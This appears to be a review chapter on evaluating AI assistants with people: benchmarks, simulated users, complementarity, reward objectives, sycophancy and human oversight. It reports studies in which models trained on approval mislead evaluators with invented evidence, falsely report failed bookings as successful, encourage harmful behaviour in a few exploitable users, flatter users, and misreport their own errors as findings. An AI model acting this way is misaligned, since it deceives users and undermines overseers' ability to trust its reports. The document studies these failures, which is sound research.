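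Cost is the main practical objection to testing AI with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes testing models alone for initial screening, using stand-ins for people during development, and using real participants only when a system is close to release. Its suggested first benchmark would use real software problems and test people's unaided skill before and after they work with the AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

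*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tested an agent with people who needed to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a literature review. Because these were people's real needs, researchers had no answer key. In one comparison, participants rated the results themselves, first after working with the agent in strict turns and then after working without that restriction. Everyone worked in turns first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference in ratings.

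### Does a better benchmark score mean a better assistant?

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete coding tasks. Each programmer worked either without AI or with one of seven models, all now old. The model either suggested code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models could not see the task description, so programmers had to explain what they wanted.

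Programmers generally worked faster with models that scored better on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. But the gains were not proportional:

| Chat models compared | Advantage on HumanEval | Reduction in programmers' time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger CodeLlama against smaller CodeLlama | 19% | 23% (3% to 39%) |
| GPT-3.5 against larger CodeLlama | 85% | 8% (−11% to 25%) |

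Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful beyond a certain point. The evidence for this is weak because only 25 to 35 people used each model, and the interval in the second row includes a reduction as large as the one in the first. They also found no significant difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but the GPT-4o group joined later and was not randomly assigned.

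The ChatBench results also suggest that benchmarks are better at ranking assistants than at predicting how much they will help. GPT-4o outscored Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who first answered on their own. Across individual questions, the correlation between the AI's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if both had measured the same thing.

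A benchmark can mislead about which tasks an AI will help with. In RealHumanEval, AI reduced the time programmers spent on data-handling tasks by 26% but increased it by 11% on algorithm puzzles, which came from HumanEval, the benchmark used to rank the models. These differences are only suggestive, but a model that can solve a puzzle alone can still slow down a programmer who has to explain the puzzle to it and check its answer.

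Evaluations should measure users' work directly, because users' preferences are not a reliable substitute. Compared with programmers who had no AI, those with GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds per task and those with the larger CodeLlama model saved 64. Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions as they typed but only 5% of CodeLlama's, so counting accepted suggestions would greatly exaggerate the difference in how much time the two models saved.

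### Can a program stand in for the user?

Simulated users, usually language models prompted to act as a person, can hold thousands of conversations cheaply and without exposing anyone to an untested system. They are useful for evaluation if an assistant does about as well with them as with people, or at least if assistants rank in the same order with both.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers were too easy to serve, giving more details at once and seldom complaining. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and a prompt describing real customers'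 habits made one simulator less realistic overall.

Real users also exposed a problem with the benchmark's automatic scoring. When it scored a conversation as a failure, people judged the conversation successful 71% of the time, and when it scored one as a success, people judged it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time.

A simulator can predict an agent's average success rate accurately for one group of people but not for another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45% of the time overall, 51% for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was 1 point too low for the first group and 11 points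 too high for the second.

On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 31% of the Americans. Chance probably explains some of this gap. Seshadri and colleagues chose these tasks because all five simulated attempts had failed, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%, depending on which model played the customer.

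A simulated user whose conversations look human may not react to an assistant as a human would. *TRACER* (2026) reports that judges could pick out the real conversation more than 98% of the time when a general language model had produced the other, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the other came from a simulator trained for the purpose. But an evaluation depends on how the simulated user responds when the assistant behaves differently.

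*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used recorded chats to compare how often real and simulated users object to an assistant's messages. Real users who replied objected after 20.5% of messages that challenged their view and 8.2% of messages that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both situations. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones came closer to the gap between real users' two rates, but objected too often overall. The exact rates are uncertain because language models labelled the messages, but the simulators differed enough that developers need to check each one separately.

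Assistants trained with simulated users improve more when the simulators have learned from real conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. Role-play can still work, since CollabLLM improved real users' satisfaction after training with a role-played user. But Suh and colleagues changed only the simulator, so their results show more directly how the choice of simulator matters.

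In ChatBench, training a user simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy with GPT-4o from 0.41 to 0.63. Testing GPT-4o alone gave a correlation of 0.49 with real users' accuracy, so the untrained simulator was worse than no simulator. With Llama, the trained simulator reached 0.65, hardly better than the 0.61 from testing Llama alone.

Simulators have done better at ranking systems. *AutoSim* (2026) compared its rankings of conversational search systems with official ones from NIST, the US standards agency. The rank correlation was 0.65 for one set of systems, meaning the two rankings ordered about 83% of pairs the same way. On two later collections it was 0.91, or about 96% of pairs. But *AutoSim* attributes this agreement to the language model's ability to judge whether a search result is relevant, not to its imitation of a user. *Training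 User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that trained simulators' ratings of tutoring and writing conversations tracked real users' ratings better than prompted simulators' ratings did, but these ratings don't show whether anyone learned or wrote better.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is a sensible compromise for choosing between assistants, but it would not work for measuring whether people lose skills, because none of these studies tested whether simulated users learn or forget as people do.

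### Is complementarity the right standard?

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is a poor standard on its own. As researchers usually define it, a team either has it or does not, so a tiny gain that takes hours of extra work counts the same as a large gain that takes none. It also compares the team only with its own members. If a person scores 40%, an AI scores 45% and the two together score 50%, they achieve complementarity despite getting half the answers wrong. An average gain can also hide harm to some people. A team that gains 4 points for four-fifths of patients and loses 10 for the rest still gains 1.2 points overall.

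They also object that nobody has a settled theory of how complementarity arises, and that researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow today's advice. Every measure of accuracy has this second limit, so it is a weak reason to single out complementarity. Reporting absolute scores, results for each group and the net gain would answer most of the other objections without a new theory.

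They propose fixing this by treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that someone is justified in accepting a computer-assisted result if the process that produced it usually gives good results. A patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis could then consider how the doctor and AI have performed together, whether their method meets medical standards, and whether the hospital trains its staff and monitors updates to the AI.

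On this view, a team can be reliable without complementarity. A person who always follows an AI that never makes mistakes will be right, even though nobody can outperform that AI. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of software. The examiner and the software nearly always agree, so closer collaboration would add little accuracy, and each extra check would take time and delay court cases. The laboratory can reasonably rely on validated methods and peer review instead of trying to increase complementarity.

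The repair gives no rule for weighing different kinds of evidence, so two hospitals could reach different conclusions from the same record. Choosing λ also requires judgement. Ferrario and colleagues suggest basing the choice on existing policy, thresholds from fields such as health economics, or consultation with the people affected, and publishing the reasons.

They also provide a reporting checklist that covers the scores of the person, the AI and the team, the costs, results for different groups, and checks on users' competence. It does not specifically require a later test without the AI, so a hospital could complete the whole checklist for the assistant in the worked example without discovering that its users had ended up 6 points behind the control group.

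## What goes wrong when human behaviour is part of the objective?

Training an assistant on an objective that depends on human behaviour creates problems that don't arise when a model works alone. The developer may be wrong about how people act. The objective may reward the assistant for getting people's approval instead of benefiting them. And because the assistant influences the person, it can sometimes raise its score by changing them.

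### Private conventions in Overcooked

In the experiments by Carroll and colleagues, the Overcooked agents that coordinated badly with people had learned by self-play, playing with copies of themselves. In this version of the game, two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Every soup earns both players 20 points.

Self-play had already produced champion Go programs, but Go is competitive, so an agent that expects a perfect opponent does better than it planned against a weak one. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play perfectly does worse than it planned when the partner makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

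Self-play also leads to arbitrary conventions. Suppose two players collide unless they walk round a ring-shaped kitchen in the same direction. Two copies that always go clockwise never collide, so training doesn't push them to learn anything else. But if people go each way half the time, an agent trained this way collides with them in half its games. Carroll and colleagues saw this in their ring-shaped kitchen, where self-play agents usually kept to one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the other.

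The remedy was to train the agent with a program that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation program scored significantly higher overall than those trained only with other agents. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level in two. Real people may have narrowed the gap by learning the self-play agents' fixed routes and keeping out of their way.

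Most later work dropped the human data and trained agents with a varied population of artificial partners. One common method includes half-trained agents among these partners to represent less skilled players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 Overcooked papers on working with unfamiliar partners, nearly all of which vary the partners but not the kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent in many kitchens might force it to learn more general conventions. Another team later found that this helps self-play agents work with people.

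Zhang and colleagues train a set of self-play agents in randomly generated kitchens, then train a final agent to work with all of them. The final agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner's move. In a test with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five other agents, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens and it had not. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The test did not include an agent trained on records of human play, so it does not show that training with varied partners and kitchens works better than training with a good human model.

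Researchers now also compare these agents with partners that use language models, as in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). But people remain harder to work with than other agents. In the 40-person study in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), teams of a person and an AI generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, partly because some participants had little experience with the game.

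A designer can detect private conventions before involving any people by pairing two agents trained the same way from different random starting points. If each agent does well with copies of itself but the two do badly together, they have learned conventions that a stranger won't share. With real users, the designer can count collisions per soup delivered, as the state-blocking study did.

### What people think the AI is trying to do

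A model that imitates recorded players leaves out how people react to the AI. People watch what the AI does, guess its goal and change their plans. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, give the example of a person and an AI who cannot talk to each other and need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to the person. An AI that assumes the person will take the nearest tool makes a long trip for the extinguisher. But if the AI heads for the hydrant, the person can see this and fetch the extinguisher instead. The longer of the two trips then takes 9 steps instead of 12.

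To plan this way, the AI needs to predict what the person will infer from its moves. Yu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

belief in a goal after seeing some moves ∝ belief beforehand × probability of those moves given that goal

Suppose a person thinks the AI's goal is equally likely to be the hydrant or the extinguisher, and each step left has a probability of 80% if the goal is the hydrant and 40% if it is the extinguisher. After one step left, the person should think the hydrant is 67% likely to be the goal, and after a second, 80%. Yu and colleagues also trained agents with a bonus for moves that made their goal easy to guess.

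The experiments had about 1,000 online participants in total. In the final one, a person and an AI scored only if they reached matching goals without colliding. People did better with an AI that modelled their beliefs than with one that modelled only their behaviour or with either of two agents trained on varied populations. This supports the remedy in a small grid with a few possible goals. A wrong guess is easy to see there because the two players head for different places, but guessing what a chatbot is trying to do is much harder.

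### When approval rises and accuracy does not

In Overcooked, the score depends on how many soups are delivered, not on what anyone believes. Many assistants instead learn from what people think of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains one model to predict people's ratings and then trains the assistant to earn high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's ability to catch a model's mistakes. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. For the questions, the training rewards were based either on people's judgements of similar answers or on users' comparisons of chatbots on a public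 website. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests like those the students tended to write.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
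| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the share of evaluators' judgements that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Evaluators used all the time allowed for questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they were not making less effort. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried.

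The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had little time. But the comparison is convincing because Wen and colleagues did not set out to produce misleading answers, and two of the three rewards came from ordinary human judgements. The warning sign is that approval rises while accuracy stays flat on a sample that experts have checked without a time limit. Looking inside the model was less useful, because a detector that spotted deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models.

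The obvious remedy is to reward correct answers directly, and the same study provides evidence for it. Models trained that way became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. But developers can do this only for questions that have a correct answer, and much of what people ask a chatbot doesn't have one.

### Users who are easy to please

An average can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small, safety-trained model, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed problems such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging the behaviour. Even when only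 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A designer could easily miss this. A random check of 100 conversations would miss all of those users 13% of the time (0.98^100). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They recommend inspecting conversations like those in training. A designer should also compare how the model treats different kinds of user.

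The remedies tested in the study worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but made the model look better on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. No real people took part, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often such harm occurs in commercial products.

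### Changing what the person wants

The simulated users had fixed tastes, and the model learned to exploit them. A system that interacts with someone for months could also change their tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the usual mathematics. They write θ for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let each action *a* of the AI change it. An AI that values each step by how the person feels at the time maximises

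R(*a*₁; θ₁) + R(*a*₂; θ₂) + R(*a*₃; θ₃) + …

In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, ten rounds produce these totals:

| Whose view counts | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's view at the time | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
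| Bob's original view | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks works like the first row, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. By the same calculation, the system is rewarded for making people more predictable, more dependent or easier to please whenever that raises later scores.

Using the person's original view can also go wrong. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt it. The numbers alone can't show which view should count. If the AI were encouraging Bob to go to exercise classes that he hated at first and then loved, the first row would describe good advice.

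Limiting how far ahead the AI plans removes the incentive in this example, because showing conspiracy theories loses 100 over one round and only breaks even over two. But it would also stop an AI tutor from giving hints that help later, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people. They compared eight possible objectives. Each either allowed unwanted influence or was so restrictive that in many situations the AI could only do nothing. The comparison is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well any of these objectives would work with people.

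A designer could detect a shift like Bob's by asking people at the start what they want from a system and what they want it to avoid, then asking again months later. People's preferences change even without the system, so the designer would need a comparison group who had not used it.

### Chatbots that flatter

Experiments with flattering chatbots show that one conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong.

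They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these approaches. The table compares people who got the supportive version with those who got the critical one.

| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
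|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher and were more willing to come back for advice. A developer who relied on ratings or repeat visits would therefore choose the flattering version.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but people often took these as support. In the real conflicts, the chatbot had only the participant's account, so the participant may sometimes have been right. The studies measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they made amends.

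One easily counted sign of flattery was that supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Neither a more machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI reduced its effect on their judgements. Cheng and colleagues propose testing models for flattery before release and training them for longer-term outcomes, but did not test whether either would help.

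### How often it happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other organisations looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered if that person comes to believe something false, makes a moral judgement that is not really their own, or acts against their values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs that skill to avoid one of these outcomes. A conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured each conversation's potential to disempower the person. They used Claude to rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

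The most common severe type was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Typically, the user asked the chatbot to confirm a belief, such as that they were under surveillance, and it did so emphatically. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

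The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the AI had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

Users' ratings would not have revealed most of this. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Only conversations in which people had acted against their values or judgement scored below average, often because the user had already expressed regret. A designer therefore can't rely on complaints to find people who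 have been misled, and would need to check what users now believe.

Problem conversations became more common in this rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the models changed, different people gave ratings, or users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

The severity figures are also uncertain. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and Claude could confuse moderate with severe and still be within one level. The study covers one company's users, looks at each conversation in isolation, and does not compare the chatbot's advice with what a friend would have said.

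The researchers tested whether ordinary training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Using raw user ratings instead might have made the problem worse.

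### Would an assistance game remove the incentive to deceive?

The person and the assistant in an assistance game share a reward, so the assistant gains nothing from approval alone. If it places the wrong block and persuades the person that it was the right one, it still loses a point. Accurate information can't reduce the expected reward of someone who uses it perfectly, so an assistant that shares that person's goal has no reason to withhold or distort it.

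This argument assumes, among other things, that people use information well. The house valuer from the earlier model does not, because they count shared evidence twice. With an AI as precise as the valuer and an overlap of 0.8, the valuer's expected loss was 0.190 when the AI reported its estimate truthfully. If the AI secretly moved its estimate 16% of the way towards the price the valuer expected at the start, the loss would fall to 0.184, close to the best possible. A false report would therefore earn a higher shared reward, unless the person also values being told the truth and the reward includes that.

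The person's goal, θ, must also stay fixed. If θ can change, as Bob's did, and the reward follows the new θ, the assistant can earn more reward by changing what the person wants. The assistant must interpret people correctly too. If it treats every objection as a slip, it has no reason to stop when someone objects.

Finally, the training reward has to reflect what the person wants. In the Minecraft experiments, the developers had the blueprint of every house and could score each block against it. Developers have no equivalent standard for advice about a marriage, and if they use ratings from users, or from a program imitating users, they are training for approval again. The Minecraft assistant also could not send messages, so its success is no evidence that an assistant trained this way would be honest in conversation.

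## As AI gets stronger, when does a person still add something?

Designing an assistant around its user assumes that the user should stay involved. If the AI alone does better than the person with the AI, working together makes the result worse. On average across experiments, people with AI already do worse than the better of the two alone. In the model of shared evidence, handing the task to the AI eventually becomes best if the AI keeps improving and the person does not.

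As AI improves, it also becomes harder for people to raise accuracy on yes-or-no questions by overriding it. When an AI is about 95% accurate, someone who overrides 5% of its right answers has to catch every mistake just to match the AI's accuracy. With a more accurate AI, they lower accuracy even if they catch every mistake, unless they override fewer right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a person who never misses a mistake can override only about 1% of its right answers before lowering accuracy.

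### Chess and medicine

People working with computers were once the strongest chess players. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, partly because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at directing the programs towards positions that needed deeper analysis.

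Chess engines are now so much stronger than any human player that a person who changes an engine's move will usually make it worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines, most top-level games end in draws, which leaves little for human skill to decide. But chess suits the argument that people stop adding anything as AI gets stronger unusually well, because the person and the engine both see the whole board, the rules fix the goal, and nobody is held accountable for a lost game.

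The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the earlier of the two physician trials. Among its 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only ordinary reference works scored 74%. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% comes from only three attempts at the cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but the interval runs from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warn against using GPT-4 to diagnose patients without a doctor. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the facts of each case, and the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could do that itself.

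Later trials had better results with the same model. In one, 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), though physicians using it took about two minutes longer per case. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also gained, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Doctors can therefore benefit from an AI that is better than they are at written cases. None of these trials used a current model, and a stronger one might widen the gap between AI alone and doctors using AI. In ChatBench, much of GPT-4o's lead over Llama disappeared when people used them.

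Some medical AI already works without a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which an AI detected 87.2% of cases of retinopathy, an eye disease, and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it. These rates met the targets set for the US regulator, with no specialist checking the results.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support also cut the reading work by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI can improve a screening programme. But the trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed to the AI-supported results.

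### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of whether people can keep up, because nobody can look up the answers in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
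|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

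Other comparisons also suggest that the gap has closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with outstanding forecasting records. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he says they are now close.

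People may still have an advantage on less familiar kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at these than the best human forecasters, but a proper test was not yet finished. Both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, so replacing one with the other would not fix this.

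People and bots can also both be useful when they forecast equally well. If they make different mistakes, the average of their forecasts will be better than either alone. Testing this requires a mixed team. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), a public review of another team's paper, describes an experiment in which 97 researchers and a set of AI agents bet on whether published findings would hold up when repeated. Markets with both people and agents did at least as well as those with agents alone. But the experiment took place in April 2023 and covered only 30 findings. Its agents relied on 41 measured features of each claim, such as its statistics and where it was published. It is therefore weak evidence about what people would add to today's forecasting bots.

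### Research and office work

Many jobs have no single right answer to score. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore tested models on its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the best models met 65% of those standards on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Still, none of the six met the standard for employees.

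A person still contributed by catching the AI's mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Anyone who accepted the report would have believed something false, and checking it would have meant finding the error and repeating the work.

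Epoch's staff wrote the standards for their own jobs, so another employer might accept work they rejected. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, a task that Hong and colleagues removed from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt.

People have a different role in scientific peer review, where a journal can use several reviewers and people can raise criticisms that AIs miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time. A person and an AI did so only 5.1% of the time, and two people 3.4%. A panel of three AIs made only about 46% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would therefore preserve most of the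 variety, but replacing all of them would not. The AIs also added something, since 81.8% of the criticisms that only they raised were correct.

### When checking becomes the limit

If AI produces most of the work and people check it, how much they can check limits how much work can be completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the company had roughly met its target, and it labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

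| Share of code changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the increase, because there were also many more changes to review. By a rough calculation, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%).

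The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost human review had added little, or automated review had replaced it well. But reversals are a crude measure and can miss faults that appear slowly or make code harder to maintain. Engineers also learn how a system works partly by reviewing changes to it, so a company that stops doing this may later lack engineers who can fix the system.

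Choosing what people check can matter more than how much they check. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes, 20 of which contain serious faults, and reviewers have time to read 200 changes and catch 70% of the faults they see. If they choose changes at random, they will see about four faults and catch about three. If the AI flags 200 changes that contain 15 of the faults, they will catch about ten. The gain depends on how well the AI flags its own risky changes, and reviewers would still miss the five faults in changes it did not flag.

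### Can people keep improving the answer?

One reply to the automation objection is that people have information the AI lacks. Another is that they can learn to use AI better. Both are about accuracy, so they hold only while people can still improve the answer. A person may still be able to do this when the AI is better on average, because the person may know something useful about particular cases.

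Radiologists became more accurate when they saw patients' clinical histories, which the AI had never used. But a hospital could also give those histories to an AI, and the radiologists would then lose that advantage. A person has a more lasting role when information is hard to write down or people are unwilling to share it, though that role may be to supply facts rather than make the final decision. For example, members of the public who consulted medical chatbots often left out important symptoms, so a nurse who asked the right questions might help even if the AI made the diagnosis.

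Some evidence suggests that people get better with practice. At the software company, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and by about 50% as they used it more. But the company did not randomise who used AI, and higher output does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. Training does not always prevent mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had learned about AI's limitations.

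What people need to learn also changes with each new model. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Claude Fable 5.2 still does much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. Learning also has a limit, because if an AI already uses all of a person's information as well as anyone could, the best that person can learn is to accept its answer every time.

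### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if an AI always predicted correctly, someone would still have to decide how to use its predictions. Two patients with the same 10% chance of cancer may reasonably make different choices about a biopsy, because one fears the operation and the other fears missing a tumour. The AI could learn to predict each patient's choice, as an assistant does in an assistance game. But a patient's wishes can change, and the AI can influence them, so patients need a way to correct its prediction. This is a good reason for people to set goals and to be able to refuse a recommendation, but it doesn't require a doctor to recheck every scan.

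Someone must also answer for the decision. When a doctor makes a mistake, patients can identify the person responsible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that responsibility for an AI's output is spread among its developers, the organisation that introduced it and its users. This problem would remain even if the AI rarely made mistakes. However, the law could hold a hospital or developer responsible without requiring a doctor to approve each result. If the doctor lacks the time or skill to check the result, their approval does little to protect patients, even though it gives patients someone to blame.

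Keeping a person in charge for these reasons can reduce accuracy. If an AI alone is right for 99 of 100 patients and a doctor using it is right for 97, the doctor's involvement leads to two more mistakes per 100 patients. People may decide that control is worth the extra mistakes, but they can do so only if someone has measured the difference in accuracy.

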